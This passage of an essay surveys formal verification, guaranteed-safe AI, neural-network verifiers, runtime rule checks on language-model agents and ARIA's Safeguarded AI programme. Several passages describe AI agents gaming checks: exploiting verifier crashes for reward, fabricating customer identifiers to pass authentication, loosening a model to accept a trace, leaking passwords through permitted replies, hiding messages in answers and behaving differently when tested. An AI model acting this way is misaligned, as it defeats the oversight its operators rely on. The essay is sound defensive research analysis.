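Making proofs easier to produce also makes errors in the verifier more dangerous. The build tool in IronFleet reported success when the prover crashed. A person would rarely trigger that by accident and might notice the odd result. An AI system that makes thousands of attempts and is rewarded for each accepted proof could find and exploit such a flaw. Fonseca and colleagues had already remarked that the correctness of verification tools matters even more if the programmer is an adversary.

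### The specification as the bottleneck

If proof took no effort, the project imagined earlier, which lacked the resources for even a complete specification, could still specify only part of the system. Within that part, it could use a proof instead of a bounded check. Easier proof therefore weakens the case for partial analysis much more than the case for partial specification.

AI models can write specifications too, which may greatly reduce the work of writing a complete one. But a person still has to judge whether a specification describes what people want. Lahiri considers this the central bottleneck, because "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". His example is a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], where one user wants [1, 2, 3, 4] and another wants only the values that occur once, [1, 3, 4]. An AI model could choose the wrong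 reading, write a precise specification of it, and prove that its code meets that specification.

Experts can also overlook weak specifications. GPT-4 wrote one for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It required the result to contain no repetitions and every element of the result to appear in both lists. An empty result satisfies this whatever the lists contain.

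Lahiri recommends testing a specification before anyone writes the code. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3]. A good specification accepts this result and rejects altered versions such as [2]. GPT-4's specification also accepts [2], so it is too weak. In the full evaluation, automated checks of this kind found five faulty specifications or labels that human reviewers had missed. The checks depend on having the right examples and altering them in ways that resemble real mistakes. Fonseca and colleagues did something similar when they disabled parts of IronFleet's code to see whether the rest still passed.

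Another method is to ask the user about only the most doubtful cases. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, its users judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time, compared with 40% without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but a few well-chosen examples, though a very modest partial specification, appear to have prevented many misunderstandings.

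More general partial specifications can help too. AI models wrote conditions that the outputs of Java functions should satisfy, and these caught only one in eight of the real errors in a standard collection. But Lahiri regards such conditions as protection that a team can add to ordinary code with little effort and without a full proof.

Some programs can already be specified completely. A system called 3DGen turned published descriptions of 20 network message formats into formal specifications, and another tool used these to generate programs that provably read the formats correctly. The formats' designers had already decided in detail what counts as a valid message. Most software has no such description, so someone has to decide what counts as correct behavior before full correctness can be proved.

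## What does guaranteed-safe AI require?

Most of the specifications so far describe what happens inside a computer, such as which folders a user may open. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI also want to specify what an AI system may do to the outside world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined the approach and argued that safety-critical AI systems need it.

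Jeannette Wing is one of the paper's nine contributing authors; eight others led the work or formed its core. The paper cites her 2021 article on trustworthy AI as a central example of the approach. She need not have changed her mind since 1996, when she and Jackson called full verification too expensive but made an exception for safety-critical work. Dalrymple and colleagues expect some AI systems to be at least as safety-critical as aircraft and nuclear power plants.

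### World model, safety specification and verifier

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that, if the world model is right, the AI system meets the specification. Other people can check this evidence.

Under the paper's definition, an AI system is guaranteed safe if these three parts give it a quantitative safety guarantee and meet three conditions:

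- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier supplies a proof, a bound on a probability or some comparable assurance.
- The world model covers every possible future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution.

An appendix defines this formally. A policy π gives the probability of each action the system might take next, given everything it has observed and done. A world model m takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns the pair a number φ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody is seriously hurt. The verifier calculates or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range, for example at least 0.999999.

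The world model returns a set of distributions because people sometimes have no basis for choosing a single distribution. This matters in one of the paper's eight applications, the screening and synthesis of DNA and similar molecules. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen or a toxin, and to accept sequences that are good for human health. Without the second requirement, a system that rejected every sequence would pass. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The AI system must verify that each sequence's risk stays below a cautious limit.

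Suppose the limit is one in a million, and three scientific theories put a sequence's risk at one in 50 million, one in 10 million and one in 500,000. If the theories are equally likely, the average risk is about one in 1.4 million, and the sequence passes. If nobody can say how likely each theory is, a cautious verifier requires the limit to hold under all three, and the sequence fails. For this application, Dalrymple and colleagues leave the check to the AI system, describe no separate verifier and don't explain how the system would calculate the risk.

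### The options for each part

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are separate, so level 3 in one column isn't equivalent to level 3 in another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
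| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI model | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automatic search for bad inputs, guided by the system's responses |
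| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, also guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where problems seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
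| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Ordinary testing falls well short. Amazon's random tests of ShardStore, for example, would be at about level 3. The seL4 proof is at level 9 rather than higher because hardly anyone could read its 200,000 lines. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for a formal proof because people need to understand only the program that checks the proof, which can be a few hundred lines long.

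Bounded search has no level of its own. If the scope includes every case that can arise, a completed search that finds no violation is a proof about the model and belongs at level 9. Otherwise, it gives no probability of failure unless someone knows how often the system will go beyond the scope. Suppose a search finds no violation in any traffic situation with at most three vehicles nearby, and engineers establish from other evidence that at most one trip in 10,000 involves a fourth. If the model is accurate, these two results together guarantee that the chance of a violation on any trip is at most one in 10,000.

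### What may be partial

The framework already allows a lot to be partial. The world model can be incomplete, and its level of detail can depend on the specification and on how people will use the system. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm never happens. A modeller who can't predict a pedestrian can list everything the pedestrian might do and require the specification to hold in each case. Engineers can describe a car's sensors in detail and its social surroundings much more loosely.

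Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend some narrow early targets, such as a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI chips that work only in a permitted region. These are close to what Jackson and Wing had in mind, which was to specify one property chosen because its failure would do serious harm.

However, the definition is much stricter about omissions. Jackson and Wing let specifiers leave out things that would take too much work to describe. In a guaranteed-safe system, a modeller can leave out only what doesn't affect the specification, which can be hard to identify. For example, shop windows can affect a car's braking if its camera mistakes a reflection for a person.

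Any error in the world model also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a property proved relative to that model then holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. They suggest that operators could approve a system for a limited time and verify it again before it continues.

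### Why not rely on tests?

Dalrymple and colleagues insist on a quantitative guarantee and argue that experimental tests alone can't provide a strong enough one. They accept that tests can produce numbers. For example, they write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is weak evidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without failing. Reaching 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million miles would take about three million miles without a failure.

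They are more worried that conditions will change after the test. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars. An AI system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Attackers may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its safeguards within a day.

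These are good reasons not to rely on tests alone, but a world model can fail for some of the same reasons. A traffic model based on how people drove last year will also be wrong if they start to drive differently. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Regulators can then challenge those assumptions, and engineers can monitor them while the system runs. This is an advantage over test results, although engineers can't monitor assumptions they don't know they have made.

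### A neural network has no written design

Tim Rath could write a TLA+ specification of DynamoDB's replication because he had designed it. Engineers who build a neural network choose its structure and training data, and training then sets its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Nobody writes down the steps for recognising a pedestrian, so there is no design to simplify into a formal model. Often the only statement of correct behaviour is a set of labelled examples, but a formal specification must also cover inputs that nobody has collected.

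To verify a car that brakes automatically when a neural network detects something in its camera images, engineers need a model of the traffic around it. If they let other drivers in the model do anything at all, a crash is always possible and every check fails. To get a useful answer, they have to add probabilities estimated from data.

Verifying a neural network also requires a specification, and nobody can define "pedestrian" as a formula over pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead. For example, a self-driving car might have to stay at least two metres from any obstacle while moving. If it is travelling at 15 metres per second and brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared, it needs 15 metres to stop. It travels another three metres if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. With the two-metre margin, the network must therefore report every obstacle while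 it is still at least 20 metres away.

That is a precise requirement, but engineers still have to show that the network meets it. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, each with 256 possible settings, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits. Most of them look like noise. Checking meaningful changes to the road scene, such as a different time of day, would be more useful, but this requires a program that turns scene descriptions into realistic images.

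The hardest properties concern effects on people. Whether a chatbot's medical advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting point for defining harm, in which each outcome has a rating from 0 to 1 and a default rating represents what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and another action would have led to a better one. Suppose a patient follows the advice and ends up at 0.5, when different advice would have led to 0.8. The advice was harmful if the default is 0.7 but not if it is 0.4. Someone has to choose the default, and the verifier needs a world model that can predict both outcomes.

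### What neural-network verification can handle

Without a world model, a verifier can only check claims about how a network's inputs relate to its outputs, such as "no small change to this image will change its label". Researchers have made considerable progress on verifying such claims.

A typical neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. Suppose the input x is between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and the network adds the two outputs. The verifier must prove that this sum never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation shows only that the sum is at most 2. The verifier then splits the problem at x = 0. On either side, one of the neurons outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1. This proves the claim for all of the infinitely many inputs between −1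 and 1.

In a network with 300 such neurons, splitting on every one could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The leading tools calculate much tighter bounds, so they need far fewer splits.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, compared seven tools. The best result on each of four sets of questions was as follows:

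| Network | Parameters | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Two sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |

A tool settled a question by proving the claim or finding a counterexample. For the aircraft networks, the best tools proved 139 claims and refuted 47. Size is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, since the vision transformers were far smaller than VGG-16. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain more complicated operations. The transformer questions were also harder because the organisers had removed the easiest claims, and each tool had only 100 seconds per question.

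The sentence classifiers are less relevant to chatbots than they sound, because the proofs don't cover the separate language model that first processed the sentences. That model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, which was then reduced to 30 numbers. The tools checked only the small network that classified those numbers.

These tools analyse the network itself, so they avoid the gap between a TLA+ model and its code, but they can still be wrong. One test set contained 50 false claims, each with a deliberately hidden counterexample. The winning tool, whose developers had proposed the set, found all 50 counterexamples, but the results list two other tools as having verified 12 and 18 of the claims. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that disproved a claim on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently.

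Other researchers check a network together with the physical system it controls, such as a vehicle. This requires a small world model, which consists of equations for how the physical system moves. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a competition for this kind of verification.

According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the main verification techniques still work only on small networks, so they cannot yet verify large language models. Most defences for language models, including training on human feedback, have no provable guarantees. The paper predicts that researchers will eventually verify individual properties of AI models with billions of parameters. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explores another approach, which is to relate transformers to simpler mathematical machines that are easier to analyse.

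However, guaranteed-safe AI doesn't always require verifying the AI model. The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, even if nobody understands how the AI model produced it. In another application that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, a language model translates a program from C to Rust. The verifier must show that the two programs do the same thing and that the new one is free of certain security flaws. The world model covers only the program's permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Researchers can already produce such proofs for some simple programs, and the size of the language model doesn't affect the proof. A verifier could also check medical advice, but it would need a model of the patient.

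## Could guaranteed-safe AI take the same lightweight route?

Checking an AI model's outputs one at a time avoids having to verify the neural network itself, but guaranteed-safe AI still requires a proof or a bound on the risk of each output. In a lightweight version, engineers would instead state a few properties whose failure would do serious harm, have a machine search for violations, and check the AI system's actions against written rules while it runs. Researchers already do some of this for self-driving cars and AI agents, mostly without promising the guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues want.

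### The four partialities applied to AI

Jackson and Wing's four partialities correspond fairly well to the parts of guaranteed-safe AI, although this comparison is an inference that neither the 1996 article nor the 2024 paper makes:

| Partiality | Part affected | Lightweight version | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Safety specification | Rules about recorded actions, such as "authenticate the customer before opening an order" | Claims about harm or intent |
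| Modelling | World model | Only the surroundings that matter most to a few chosen risks | Coverage of everything that could affect the specification |
| Analysis | Verifier | A search for violations, or a check on each action as it happens | A proof or a bound on the probability of failure |
| Composition | All three | Several separate sets of rules and simulators for one system | A result about the whole system |

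*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) treats an agent's run as a log of events and lists rules that a program could check against the log. For example, an agent may not use a permission after someone has revoked it, and a sub-agent may hold only permissions that its parent holds. Other rules are harder to define precisely. If a cooking agent must not use rotten food, something has to decide which food is rotten, probably another AI model, which can be wrong.

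Whether a run obeys a precise rule can depend on how the run is logged. Suppose a rule forbids acquiring a file twice without releasing it in between. An agent acquires the file and hands the work to a sub-agent, which also acquires it. The run obeys the rule if the log records the first agent's release before the sub-agent starts, but breaks it if the log records the release after the sub-agent finishes. Barke and Murali conclude that the method for turning runs into logs must also be carefully defined.

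Combining rules is as difficult for agents as it was for the file-sharing service. Suppose a bank's agent must tell customers before it freezes their accounts, and must never contact a customer under investigation for fraud. Someone checking each rule separately would find nothing wrong, but the agent can't obey both when it needs to freeze a suspect's account.

### Searching simulated traffic

Scenic and VerifAI, both from 2019, apply partial specification to systems such as self-driving cars. Scenic is a language for describing scenes. An engineer might write that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van between 10 and 40 metres ahead, and leave the exact distance, the weather and the pedestrian's speed open. VerifAI chooses values for the open details, runs each scene in a simulator, and measures how close the car came to breaking a stated requirement. It can use these measurements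 to pick scenes more likely to cause a failure.

The car in the earlier braking example needs 18 metres to stop from 15 metres per second and must stay at least two metres from any obstacle. If the pedestrian appears 30 metres ahead, the car stops 12 metres short. At 22 metres it stops four metres short, so the search tries closer distances. At 19 metres it stops only one metre short, which violates the requirement. No car with those brakes could have done better at that speed, so the fault is not in the neural network, and the remedy is to drive more slowly past parked vans. But if the car also violates the requirement when the pedestrian appears at 25 metres, it must have taken more than half a second to start braking, and the engineers should look at the network.

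On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, this kind of search would be at about level 4, well short of what they require for strong guarantees.

*A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) applies the two tools to LaneGCN, an AI model that predicts how other road users will move. It also reports that researchers had already used VerifAI to evaluate a full autopilot for a competition, and to find failures in a system that taxis aircraft, debug the system, and retrain it. The taxiing work is close to the cycle that Jackson and Wing recommended, with retraining in place of a corrected design.

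A failure in simulation may come from an error in the simulator rather than the car. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) extended the method to the real world, using VerifAI to help identify which simulated scenes were worth repeating on a test track. Such tests check the simulator against reality, roughly as conformance checking compares a TLA+ model with the code. If a scene is dangerous in simulation but harmless on the track, the engineers have only lost some time, but in the opposite case the search has missed a real failure. To find such misses, engineers also need to repeat some scenes that the car handled safely in simulation.

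### Checking an agent's actions against rules

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on agents that use language models, many of them about specifying and checking what the agents do. AgentSpec, one of the systems it covers, lets a user write rules and choose what happens when an action breaks one, such as blocking or recording the action. It prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by agents in physical settings. Checking a rule took milliseconds.

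Agent-C intervenes earlier, while the language model is still writing its next action. The model writes the action a fragment at a time, and Agent-C uses a solver to exclude fragments that would lead to a forbidden action. This raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's task-completion score also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6%, because Agent-C steers the model to a permitted action instead of just blocking the forbidden one.

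ProbGuard estimates risk from earlier runs. Suppose a household agent has left a pan on a hot stove in 100 recorded runs, three of which ended in a fire. If the user wants a warning whenever the risk exceeds 2%, ProbGuard would give one as soon as the agent leaves the pan. In driving tests, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, with no false alarms. It also reduced household agents' unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, while the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks.

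AgentProof checks an agent's workflow before it runs, much as Alloy or TLC checks a design. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects, and 55% broke a policy on where a human must be involved. The check took less than a second for workflows of up to 5,000 steps. But it only works if someone has laid out the workflow in advance, and most agents decide what to do as they go.

These figures show that rule checking is practical, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work elsewhere. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, because each rested on one or two studies in narrow settings. Their first search also missed ten relevant studies, which they found when they repeated it in September 2026. They also point out that checks made while an agent runs cover single actions or short sequences, so a plan can be harmful even if every step passes.

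*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) measured how such checks affect whole tasks. Two small AI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, acted as agents for airline and retail customers. The checks intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both successfully and safely. GPT-OSS-20B recovered from blocked actions 21% of the time on simpler tasks and almost never on complex retail tasks.

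Blocking 94% of bad actions can still leave many tasks unsafe. If each bad action has an independent 6% chance of getting through, an agent that attempts ten will get at least one through about 46% of the time. Sah found that most unsafe completions came from agents making up customer identifiers to get past authentication. A rule that requires authentication before an agent opens an order won't prevent this unless something also checks that the identifier is genuine. Dantas and colleagues compared seven systems and found that only Agent-C addressed this problem, and only partially.

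Sah's result comes from one benchmark and two AI models far weaker than today's best. More capable agents might be better at recovering from a blocked action, but also better at finding ways around the rules. Agent-C's results suggest that blocking actions reduces an agent's performance much less if the system helps the agent find a permitted action.

A small experiment on negotiation shows a similar gap between following a procedure and behaving as its designers hoped. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) developed a check on the messages between agents that they call "much lighter-weight than full model checking". They also ran an auction where honest bidding was the best strategy. One AI model bid its true valuation in all 30 trials, while the other did so in only one.

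### The case for a lighter version

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) gives several reasons to doubt that proof will do much for AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among many. He did not propose a lightweight form of guaranteed-safe AI, but some of his reasons favour such an approach.

He maintains Hypothesis, a Python testing library that he says about a million developers use. A programmer states a property, such as "decoding an encoded message gives back the original", and Hypothesis runs the code on many generated messages to look for one that violates the property. The programmer doesn't need a complete specification of the encoder. The library's popularity suggests that many programmers will state properties if they get useful results right away, as Jackson and Wing expected.

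Hatfield-Dodds argued that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. He also objected that a world model only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to show that it matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each thing would or wouldn't happen. This is one way to follow Jackson and Wing's advice to identify the risks first.

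Errors in specifications are another argument for the lightweight route. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o, an AI model from 2024, translated ordinary descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Of its translations, 96.1% were valid in form, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer AI models may do much better, but if most specifications are wrong, proofs that a system meets them are worth little. A tool that shows people concrete examples of what a specification allows would help more. Dantas and colleagues conclude only that a wrong specification gives false assurance. The preference for examples over proofs is an inference from what Jackson and Wing wrote about draft specifications.

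### What may not carry over from software

Bounded checking relies on the small-scope hypothesis, which has considerable support for ordinary programs. Nobody has established anything similar for neural networks, and it isn't obvious what a small case would be. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions only in response to one particular 12-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 2 × 10⁵⁶ phrases of that length, so even short inputs are far too numerous to test exhaustively. For self-driving cars, the number of nearby vehicles and pedestrians might be a better measure of size. Engineers could check how many vehicles and pedestrians each known failure requires, but that wouldn't account for failures caused by an unusual reflection or a dirty camera.

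A counterexample is also less useful when the system has no clean repair. Rath could correct DynamoDB's design and run TLC again. If a car's neural network misses a pedestrian at dusk, engineers can add similar images to the training data, but retraining may change what the network does in other situations. They then have to repeat the tests it passed before, and they may never learn why it failed. Sometimes they can change something else instead, for example by making the car drive more slowly at dusk. Similarly, engineers can add a rule for an agent without retraining the AI model.

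Omissions become more dangerous when the system can exploit them. Barke and Murali describe an agent that reads an email, leaks a password, and then sends a reply. If its rules cover only reading and sending email, the check finds nothing wrong. They suggest forbidding every action the rules don't explicitly allow, which would catch the leak. But an agent allowed to write replies could still put the password in one. An agent trying to complete a task may find such gaps, which an ordinary program doesn't look for. Sah's agents did this with made-up identifiers, and agents in Specula did something similar when they loosened a model until it accepted a trace.

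*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, proposes a strict way to prevent an AI system from hiding messages in its answers. The verifier would require a proof that the system's answer is correct and that no other answer is. The system could then only give that answer or refuse, which leaves it one bit of choice and almost no room to hide a message. A lightweight check can't provide such a proof, because failing to find a second correct answer doesn't prove that none exists. Few tasks have only one correct answer, though, so the defence also suggests limiting the system's freedom to choose among correct answers.

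The harm a missed error could do matters most. Suppose a search finds nine of a system's ten errors. If the system is an online shop, its developers can fix the nine, recover from the tenth when it happens, and be much better off. If the system is an AI and the tenth error would let someone make a pathogen, fixing the nine reduces the danger, but nobody should switch the system on, and its developers can't learn this from the search. This is a good reason not to approve a dangerous system based on a lightweight check, though such a check could still find errors earlier. Jackson's later demand for strong evidence about a few critical properties is a better model for approval.

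### Dickson's objections and the reply

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names Hatfield-Dodds's talk and Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as the two most substantial criticisms of the approach. Neither Dickson nor the reply considers a lightweight version, so any conclusion about how the objections apply to such a version is an inference.

Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply only to simplified descriptions of the world. Engineers had verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. The reply accepts that every model is imperfect but argues that a model can be right without being exact. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature is reliable as long as the temperature stays below 50. The reply also cites a Google DeepMind table-tennis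 robot, trained in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people.

That robot is a better argument for a lightweight approach than for a guarantee. The reply acknowledges that nobody had established a limit on the error in the springs. The model was good enough for table tennis because a mistake loses only a point. Dickson himself wrote that the claims would be "much more reasonable" if researchers sought only rough estimates of failure rates.

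His objection affects the two parts of a lightweight version differently. A search in simulation depends on the simulator, but a wrong simulator does less damage if engineers use it to find failures and then confirm them on a track. A rule such as "never spend more than £100" needs hardly any model of the world, since a program can add up the payments, but it does not check whether the agent spent the money well.

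Dickson also expects guarantees to cover "short periods of time" at best. In reply, the defence describes a system with two controllers, an advanced one that nobody fully trusts and a simpler backup. The verifier only has to show that the system will stay in a state from which the backup can recover over the next couple of steps, not that the advanced controller will be safe forever. For instance, if a car's backup controller can always brake to a stop, the verifier only needs to check that the car keeps enough room to brake.

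A lightweight version could copy this arrangement, and checks on agents already cover only the near future. The arrangement would work poorly for irreversible actions. Once an agent has published a password, there is no safe state to return to, so the check must stop the action before it happens.

The two sides disagree most about biology. Dickson doubts that anyone will build a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it is safe, and Hatfield-Dodds said that a similar proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro called for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The reply proposes a narrower test. For each protein a virus's genes encode, scientists would model whether it could help the virus enter a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus would count as unable to infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the reply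 admits that scientists cannot currently run it.

A lightweight machine could compare each order with a list of known pathogens. That is much easier, but it would miss a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing on the list, which is the main worry with AI-designed organisms. The objection is therefore even stronger against a lightweight version here. The reply largely agrees with Dickson about chatbots, saying that formally specifying safe conversation "seems intractable", and describes electrical grids and supply chains as much more promising.

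Dickson also raises the practical problem that someone who receives a proof about a machine can't easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of them. The reply suggests using cryptography and secure hardware to link the proof to the machine. Users of a lightweight system would need something similar, because a customer of an online agent can't see whether the company has switched on its rule checks.

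### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally directed. The programme's first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", which lets an AI system act only after verification.

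In November 2025 ARIA dropped the part of the programme meant to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading AI models had each been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities he wanted would therefore probably arrive without ARIA's help. He had already thought it likely that none of the applicants would be worth funding. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping that part of the programme immediately.

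Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools for modelling and verification. She judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She points to an earlier American programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

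ARIA's programme has become more partial in modelling. On its *Funding opportunities* page, ARIA offers £20 million for software components whose "key security properties" have machine-checked proofs. Jackson and Wing advised choosing a few important properties of selected components in this way. Judged by the four partialities, though, the change mostly isn't a turn to lightweight methods, and ARIA doesn't describe it as one.

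But ARIA has kept the proofs. Dalrymple wants AI systems to write code along with a proof that a small trusted program can check. He argues that a proof is much harder to cheat than tests because it must cover every case. Ammann includes runtime monitoring, but only as an extra layer of defence. ARIA's approach is closer to AMD's proof of its division microcode than to Alloy.

The programme's approach to language is nearly the opposite of the 1996 advice. Ammann wants a common foundation for describing software, physical processes, chance and neural networks together, including systems with infinitely many states. Jackson and Wing would have worried that no machine could analyse such a language. Ammann's answer is to have AI do the difficult search and a small program do only the checking.

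For example, it may be impossible to find a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, but an AI system could instead look for a quantity that falls at every step until the grid is stable, much like the remainder in Hoare's division loop. Finding such a quantity can be very hard, but checking one is much easier. Ammann also hopes to combine separate models through category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. If that works, it would address the composition problem that Jackson and Wing left open.

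So Safeguarded AI still aims for proof, but it has chosen a narrower target and changed what it wants to prove things about. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections used by power grids and water systems. A firewall need not contain an AI model, and proving it correct doesn't show whether an AI agent elsewhere will behave safely. Hatfield-Dodds had broadly welcomed the use of AI to produce verified software, but warned that it was no substitute for work on AI safety. Ammann still plans to move on to AI-controlled systems, with a monitor and a backup controller covered by the same guarantee.

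Ammann also acknowledges a difficulty that every approach to specification faces. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, she told potential applicants that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting those right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight funded research projects in cybersecurity. The call for teams to build verified components is still open, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page lists 31 October 2026 as the next deadline. ARIA plans to fund three to six of these teams, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and to have other specialists attack what they build. The attackers will be free to target whatever the proofs don't cover, which is where Fonseca and colleagues found all 16 errors in their study.
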